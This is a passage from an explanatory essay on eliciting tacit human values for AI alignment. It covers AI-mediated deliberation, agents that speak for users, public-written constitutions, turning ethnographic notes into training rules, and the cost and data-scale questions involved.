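After 67% of rounds, participants said that the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. After 60%, they said their view had not changed. They must therefore have given both answers in at least 27% of cases. We would expect this if a mediator can find words for tacit values that people already held. But the participants' opinions averaged 65 words, and the machine's statements were usually much longer and more polished. People also tend to accept fluent descriptions of themselves,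 as the experiments on personality profiles and choice blindness showed.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, argues that AI mediation could ease Fishkin's trilemma because a machine can read far more opinions than a human mediator can. A thousand residents could split into 100 tables of ten, and the system could then merge the tables' statements in two further stages. Nobody has shown that this works, and the researchers warn that statements written to please very large groups may be short and bland.

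The assessment also identifies a problem with equality. Each person has one vote in the simulated election, but the model predicts that vote from what the person wrote. If its predictions are less accurate for people who struggle to express themselves or who write in non-standard English, the result will favour articulate people. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the predictions, and having an AI system help them clarify their views beforehand. Like an AI interviewer, that system may supply their words and perhaps their values too.

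### AI agents that deliberate for people

When a machine mediates, people still have to write, read and vote. Two projects in 2026 tried handing those jobs to machines too. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions without the user, write an opinion from the notes and rank proposed statements. Users can correct anything it has written.

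An agent can sometimes infer views its user never stated. The predictions that Park's team made from two-hour interviews were often right about questions the interviews had not answered directly. But inference works best when a person resembles others who say similar things, and tacit values may be where they differ. If an agent's notes contain nothing about a subject, it may fall back on the answer that is typical according to its underlying model.

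The website's records suggest that this happens. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.75 to others in the same discussion, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.65 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the people interviewed may have been unusual. Still, interviewing people about the topic seems to preserve some of the distinctiveness missing from opinions based on general notes.

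Users could in principle catch the errors, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion their agent wrote. When someone does revise one, the website cannot distinguish a correction of the agent's error from a change of mind.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested three ways for 746 Americans to divide an imaginary AI safety budget. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 on average when they joined a discussion in which all the other speakers were AI agents, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and decided alone. The study did not include a discussion among people, but when participants were asked to compare one with being represented by an agent, they split evenly.

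Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, but an agent can report the care worker's objection to a ban on residents pouring tea only if the worker has already expressed it or something close to it. If the worker would notice the value only when a colleague proposed the ban, they have to hear the proposal themselves. Agents might therefore be more useful for finding disagreements and bringing them back to people. An agent could tell the worker that a colleague considers waiting dangerous, and ask for a reply.

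### Constructed or revealed?

Many psychologists think that people construct at least some of their preferences while answering questions about them. In experiments from the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been reporting a ranking they already held, choosing and pricing should have produced the same order. On this view, the care worker might construct an answer about scalds when the manager asks about the tea round, and another about dignity when the resident's daughter asks.

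The opposing view is that reflection reveals what a person held all along. The economist Charles Plott proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, so their first answers are often mistaken. For example, someone who has never thought about how chatbots store conversations may answer a survey question about it carelessly, then realise that storing them violates something they have always cared about.

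Moral Graph Elicitation takes its definition of values from Charles Taylor, who held a position between the two. He thought that putting a vague sense of what matters into words partly changes it, but that some words are still more faithful to it than others. This seems the most plausible account of the worker's answer to the colleague. Something made the worker wait on all those afternoons, but it may have been less definite than the principle they now defend.

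Several kinds of evidence could help show which process was at work in a particular case.

| Evidence | If discussion uncovered the value | If discussion created it |
|---|---|---|
| What people did before the discussion | It fits the value | It need not fit |
| Groups with different moderators and opening questions | Similar people reach similar values | Their values depend on the moderator or opening question |
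| A survey months later | The value usually remains | The value may fade |

Past conduct is the best of these tests because a discussion cannot change it. If the worker waited during most of the 50 tea rounds before the meeting, whenever there was time, they probably did not invent the value they announced there. Conduct alone cannot settle the matter, because the worker might have waited only to rest sore feet. None of the deliberation studies here checked what participants had done beforehand.

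When Tessler's team ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the United Kingdom, separate groups tended to move in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. We would expect this shared movement if deliberation uncovers values people already hold, but the same machine wrote the statements for every group and could have influenced them all in the same way. The researchers found no clear link between the side the statements favoured and the direction groups moved. Views on Brexit did not change, perhaps because people had argued about it for years and had little left to discover or construct.

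In the Meta forum, national samples given similar briefing materials sometimes moved in opposite directions. Spaniards became more favourable to humanlike chatbots, while Germans became less so. This counts against the idea that the materials simply pushed everyone towards one answer, but deliberation could have either uncovered different values in the two countries or created them.

Whether a change lasts is limited evidence of whether deliberation uncovered a value or created it. A created value can last, especially if someone has defended it in front of colleagues, and a value that staff already held may not show when they are rushed. The Meta forum surveyed people only twice, so it cannot show whether its changes lasted. A year after America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of about 500 US voters, participants still differed from a control group in how they voted. The researchers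 attributed this to greater political engagement, which is different from keeping a particular value.

How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose of the deliberation. A value that people formed during the discussion is an error in a record of what existing text leaves out. But a view they formed after hearing both sides may be a better guide than the one they arrived with when the purpose is to decide how a chatbot should treat their data.

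### What people cannot or will not say in public

Deliberation rewards people who can give reasons, so it may filter out the values that are hardest to find in text. Anthis and colleagues cite many critics, including Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young, who argue that real discussions favour people who already have power and status. STELA's researchers built rules from participants' comments, so someone who could say only that a reply had a bad "vibe", as some did about images in the South Asian workshops, would have given them little to work with.

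Giving reasons can also push a person towards whatever is easiest to justify. In a 1993 experiment, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first had to explain their likes and dislikes were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and about three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. It is easier to explain why a joke is funny than why a Monet is pleasant to live with. The students were choosing decorations, and they chose alone, but a care worker in a group discussion could similarly talk about scalds because a sense of someone's dignity is hard to describe.

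One reply is that deliberation need not depend on reasons alone. STELA collected private ratings before and after each discussion, and participants can use a rating to register an objection that nobody could explain. Young herself argued that public discussion should include stories. A worker who cannot defend a principle could describe the afternoon when the resident poured drinks for her visiting sister. A second reply is that other people may find the words that the worker lacks. A colleague might say "you let her be the host", and the worker might recognise it immediately.

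These replies work better for values that are hard to express than for values people hide. A worker who waits because this resident is their favourite will not say so in front of the manager. Private mediation helps, because participants in the Habermas Machine never face one another and their names can be kept off their opinions. But they still have to trust whoever runs the machine, and they lose the chance to build the trust in one another that might lead someone to admit something awkward.

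### Confident speakers, agreement and framing

In face-to-face groups, people with higher status often talk more. The Stanford platform's speaking queue and the Habermas Machine's equal votes are sensible responses, but AI delegates could make influence unequal again. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis's team found that agents had more influence on the final budget if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. People who learned this could gain influence by giving their agents the same instructions.

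Pressure to agree can distort the record even when nobody dominates. In the Habermas Machine experiments, views shifted towards the majority overall, although minorities grew in 20% to 26% of rounds. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never made consensus the goal of discussion, so a system that optimises for it may undermine deliberation. The system's creators reply that a group statement can also record where people disagree.

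Vagueness may be the more serious problem with seeking consensus on tacit values. Low's team compared ten ways of producing a group statement and used AI judges to score the results. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving specific guidance, because statements that stay close to what everyone shares tend to become generic. A care home that asked its staff for a statement they could all support might get "we treat residents with respect", which is the slogan an interviewer would have started from. The objections people raised during the discussion would be more informative, so organisers should keep them. STELA did not require agreement, and it kept rules that mattered to only one community, such as the African American participants' rule against inferring race from skin colour.

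Organisers also influence the outcome by choosing the questions and examples. STELA's conversations were all based on themes of hateful or toxic speech, so they were unlikely to reveal what participants value in a chatbot that helps them cook. The Meta forum asked whether chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", which includes an argument in favour, though opinion still moved against the proposal. STELA partly corrected for its organisers' choices by asking participants in the first sessions what was missing and using their answers to choose examples for the second sessions.

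### Cost

STELA paid each participant $150, or $6,600 in total. A moderator and a researcher attended all eight sessions, which adds about $22 per participant at the $40 an hour assumed earlier for an interviewer. The resulting $172 per participant is about 16 times the estimated cost of an AI interview, and it excludes recruitment, expert reviews and the work of turning the discussions into rules.

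A weekend of deliberative polling would cost about $200 per participant, assuming ten hours at $20 an hour. Recruitment would add to this. For example, the Meta forum's organisers surveyed more than 16,000 people to find their participants and control group. The Habermas Machine covers three questions in an hour, for about $20 per person plus a small computing cost. Each extra discussion between delegates would cost almost nothing, but researchers would still need to interview people about new topics for their agents to contribute anything distinctive.

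In a care home, money may be less of an obstacle than staffing. A 90-minute discussion among five workers takes seven and a half hours of care away from residents. A home with two workers on duty for 30 residents would have to hire cover or hold the discussion after the shift, when workers with children to collect would be the first to leave.

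## What survives when this material is used to train a model?

A discussion group produces a recording, some ratings and perhaps a statement that everyone could accept. This material affects an AI system only after a developer converts it into something a model can learn from, or at least read. Developers have five main ways to do this, and most of them turn experience back into words or reduce it to a number.

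| Route | What reaches the model | What usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Which of two answers someone preferred | The reason and the situation |
| Written principles | A sentence for judging answers | Exceptions, and what people would give up for the value |
| Retrieved examples | Passages from notes or interviews, supplied along with a question | Anything the search fails to find |
| Fine-tuning | Example conversations, or the transcripts themselves | Anything the writer or speaker left out |
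| Video and signals | Images, sound, or a reward calculated from a reaction | People's reasons, unless someone adds them in words |

Training directly on video goes the longest without putting the material into words. A model that learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording could pick up timing and distance that nobody has described. But it learns what people usually do, whether or not they value it, and developers who want to correct this have to add labels or captions. Even less survives from brain signals, since the robot in Kim's experiments received a single number for each segment of brain activity.

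### From field note to rule

Suppose an ethnographer's note on the tea round says that the worker put the pot in front of the resident, stepped back and looked out of the window while the resident poured. The resident then offered the worker a biscuit. Two days later, when a colleague was off sick, the worker poured the resident's tea and apologised.

A researcher might summarise the note as "When there is time, the worker lets the resident pour, because she enjoys being the host." A team could then merge this with notes from other homes into "Staff should support residents' independence." Finally, someone would rewrite that for training as "Choose the response that most supports people's independence."

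Each step is reasonable, and a model can apply the final rule to millions of conversations. But the rule leaves out the worker's apology, which was the best evidence that they still cared about the value on a day when they could not act on it. It also leaves out the biscuit, and with it the idea that the resident was playing host. A chatbot that followed the rule might encourage a man to make his own tea a week after he scalded himself. A model could also have learned everything in the rule from a nursing textbook.

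A retrieval system would keep the note whole. It could search a library of field notes and show this one to the model when it seemed relevant. The model would not change, though, and the search would have to match a note about a teapot to a question about a frail grandfather who wants to carve the turkey.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, fine-tuned a language model on written principles gathered from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), who describe the work in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe it is the first such model. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave and contributed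 1,127 statements of their own. Moderators cut these to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that this kind of training cannot meet, such as reporting illegal activity.

Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the estimated chance that a member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the chance for the other group. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.72 and just miss the effective cut-off of 0.723. This scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but also removes values that matter greatly to only one group. The researchers kept 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own principles for Claude, and reworded them for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

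The public's principles shared about half of their concepts with Anthropic's, but they emphasised impartiality and accessibility more, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. STELA's focus groups also cared more about impartiality than developers did, so two quite different methods led to the same finding on impartiality.

The researchers trained one model on each set of principles, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds. In this training, a model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, then learns from an AI judge's choices between pairs of answers. The researchers tested both models for stereotyping with questions that do not contain enough information to answer. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories. Its improvement was comparatively large on disability, which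 fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The two models' scores for knowledge and mathematics differed by less than half a percentage point. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. Their harm ratings differed slightly, but it is unclear which model was more harmful because the score is labeled "harmfulness" in the paper's table and "harmlessness" in its text.

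Public input therefore changed a model's behaviour. It is less clear whether the model behaved as the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely it followed its principles or ask participants to judge it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow individual principles. The participants also contributed only rules they could already put into words, so the project provides little evidence about tacit values.

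CIP's *Community Models* describes a successor that involves no training. The model reads a community's principles along with each question, drafts an answer, checks it against the principles and revises it. One community, made up of people re-entering society after long prison terms, wrote principles that put legal advice ahead of contact with a parole officer. CIP thinks an outside expert panel would probably not have suggested this. But participants often offered abstract values, such as "be fair", before concrete needs, and they made little use of the finished chatbots.

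### Keeping the reasons

Situated annotation, which would record the values behind each rater's choice, was only a proposal, but *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) put a similar idea into practice. In one example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask for clarification. The annotator chose the longer one because the shorter one came across as "a little snarky" and dismissively asked the user to rephrase the question in English. A system given only the choice might infer that people like detail.

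In their method, published in January 2026, a language model rewrites each such reason as a general principle, and software groups similar principles. The model then summarises the five most central principles in each group, and the researchers keep the summaries that best predict people's choices. These summaries make up half of a ten-principle constitution. The other half comes from a survey that asked people how AI should behave in general, because annotators seldom mention values that a model already respects.

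Of 51 people who compared this constitution with one built from labels alone, 41 preferred it for themselves. The researchers also trained a copy of the same small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two copies scored almost identically on standard tests of knowledge and bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the copy trained on this constitution and 37% from the other.

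The reasons may not explain the improvement, however, because the rival constitution also lacked the principles from the survey. Safety came up in 10.7% of survey answers but only 2.5% of annotators' reasons, and fairness came up in 11.5% of survey answers but only 0.7% of reasons. The survey could therefore account for much of the improvement. Testing a third version, with the reasons but without the survey, would have shown how much the reasons contributed on their own.

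In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons and also how their values relate to one another and to the social settings they hold them in. The name partly echoes thick description. They argue that a ranking of preferences leaves out the reasons behind it, while plain text can include those reasons but doesn't restrict what people can write. For example, they think nobody could consistently apply "The AI should be fun", the kind of statement that collective constitutions produce.

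They suggest four ways to be more selective. A system could exclude criteria that are only a means to something else, or require evidence that a community actually lives by a norm. It could check whether a value holds up from many people's points of view, or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. Moral Graph Elicitation does the first through its values cards and the last through its votes on which values are wiser.

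A record of this kind would keep much more of a field note than a one-line rule does. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Someone also has to choose the structure, which could filter out less respectable motives, as Moral Graph Elicitation does. It is also unclear whether a model trained on structured records would behave differently from one trained on the same content in ordinary sentences.

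### AI readers of ethnography

Extracting structured records from thousands of pages of field notes is slow, so developers will be tempted to give the work to a model. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (January 2026). They gave seven models 567 ethnographic descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures and asked which features each ritual had. The scores below penalize both missed features and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

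| Type of item | Score |
|---|---|
| The ritual's purpose, such as a funeral or an initiation | Above 0.60 for the best models |
| Movement, such as dancing or singing | Above 0.60 for the best models |
| Psychological discomfort, level of arousal, form of the ritual | Below 0.30 |
| All 115 features in the main test | 0.41 for the best model |

The models did best on what the ethnographer had stated outright and worst on what a reader has to infer, which would include most tacit values. People find such inferences hard too. On six other features, which two people coded independently, the models tended to do worse where the people disagreed. But the models agreed with one another much less than the two people did (0.23 compared with 0.57 on a scale that corrects for chance), so a vote among several models would probably not solve the problem.

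One expert supplied nearly all the answers in the main test, so some of the model answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, which are well behind today's best. Newer models would presumably score higher, but until someone shows that they do, a person should check any interpretation a model draws from field notes.

### A few million words among trillions

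New material is also tiny compared with what models are already trained on. Park's team interviewed 1,052 people, and the interviews averaged 6,491 words, for a total of about 6.8 million. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the corpus for the open model OLMo 2 contained 3.48 trillion words, or 3.90 trillion tokens, which is 1.12 tokens per word. At that rate, the interviews come to about 7.7 million tokens, equal to about two millionths of that corpus.

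The research institute Ai2 describes a current open corpus in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026). Ai2 trained its largest Olmicro model, which is still small by commercial standards, on 5.07 trillion tokens before any later training stages. The interviews would make up about one token in 660,000, equivalent to 48 seconds of a year spent reading the whole corpus at a steady pace.

Developers can add the material later in training, when there is less other data to dilute it. After the main training, Ai2 trained each Olmicro model on another 100 billion carefully chosen tokens, a stage called mid-training. The interviews would make up one in every 13,000 of those tokens. For comparison, one collection of synthetic mathematics made up 0.9% of the mid-training data described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Reaching 1% would take about 137,000 interviews of the same length. At the earlier estimate of $10.70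 for a half-hour AI interview, they would cost roughly $5.9 million, which a large developer could afford.

The last stages of training use far less data, and that data also seems to contain less about culture. In *The Culture Funnel* (June 2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues had a model tag 5.6 million items from public datasets for explicit cultural content.

| Training stage | Share with cultural content |
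|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 12% |
| Alignment with preferences | 18% |
| Training in reasoning | 0.8% |

Part of the drop comes from how the researchers tagged and sampled the data. They tagged whole documents from the web but only the prompts in later stages, and a long document has more chances to mention a festival or a country. They also sampled 10,000 documents from each language other than English, which gives small languages more weight than they have in the corpus. A low figure for the reasoning data is still expected, because nearly 90% of its items were mathematics. The decline is also avoidable. In two later-stage datasets that people in many countries wrote by hand, 50% and 68% of the items had cultural content. These figures cover only explicit mentions, because a tagger can't count values that people left out of the text.

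Small datasets can still have large effects late in training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the information needed to adapt a trained model to a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. They also cite earlier work in which a pretrained model learned to follow instructions well from 1,000 examples. The interview text would fill about 44 megabytes uncompressed, so its small size need not be an obstacle.

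But these results concern mathematics, translation and following instructions, which models mostly learn from the main corpus. A short training program works because it brings out knowledge the model already has. A few examples may not be enough to teach a value that is missing from the corpus, and if they do work, the model may already have known the value.

### What models may already infer

The most serious objection to collecting new material at all is that models may already be able to infer unstated values from existing text, which is full of the effects of those values. When Strimling and colleagues repeated their test of everyday American norms with newer models, GPT-5 came closer to the average rating than 97.8% of participants, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7%. In EgoNormia, even the advantage of video shrank when a stronger model reasoned from written descriptions.

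Fiction may be one source of this ability. A novel can show a character stepping back and waiting without naming the value behind it. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty estimated which training documents most influenced Olmo 3's answers. On questions about feelings, intentions and everyday social situations, the model relied unusually heavily on literature and other writing full of dialogue. When they made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its score fell further than when they made it unlearn random ones.

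The objection is strongest for norms that most people in a well-documented society share. It is weaker for smaller groups, because models understate differences between societies. It is also weaker for individuals, because giving a model someone's interview made it clearly better at predicting that person's survey answers. Different models also make some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 badly underrated not only reading in church but also waving to a friend in one's own room, perhaps because hardly anyone writes about something so ordinary.

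### The same model, with and without

An experiment could settle much of this. A developer would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would learn from the new material and the other from an equal amount of ordinary text, so that any difference comes from the content. The developer could also take a third copy, with no extra training, and instruct it to consider what people in the situation might leave unsaid. If it did as well as the copy trained on the new material, the model already had the knowledge, and an instruction was enough to bring it out.

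Members of the group concerned would then compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. These judges should not have supplied the material, and the situations should be new. Diaries could provide realistic situations. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 researchers to record moments when an AI's response did not fit the situation, starting two weeks before a workshop. Some judges should also repeat their comparisons later, as Park's participants did, to set a realistic benchmark.

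Several studies have run parts of this experiment.

| Study | What differed | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The public's principles or the company's | Standard tests and paid raters |
| Bell and colleagues | Principles from reasons and a survey, or from labels alone | Standard tests and the researchers |
| Sahu and colleagues | The same training data, with or without tags for cultural context | Standard tests |
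| Park and colleagues | Background from interviews or from demographics | Participants' own survey answers |

Sahu and colleagues found that the tags raised a small model's score on a test of social norms from 65.4% to 73.4%, though its score for cultural knowledge fell by one point. In a separate experiment, further training on only the cultural part of the data barely changed the norms score and lowered the mathematics score by five points. Keeping the context attached to existing data may therefore help more than adding more cultural data.

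Park's study is the closest to the full experiment because its participants supplied the answers the model had to predict. But the model received each person's interview before predicting that person's answers, so the study cannot show whether a value learned in training would carry over to conversations with strangers.

Nobody appears to have run the whole experiment, and CIP lists side-by-side comparisons among its ideas for future work. The judging would be cheap, at about $1,700 for a thousand five-minute comparisons paid at $20 an hour. If the judgements were largely independent, a thousand comparisons would be enough to tell a 55% preference from an even split.
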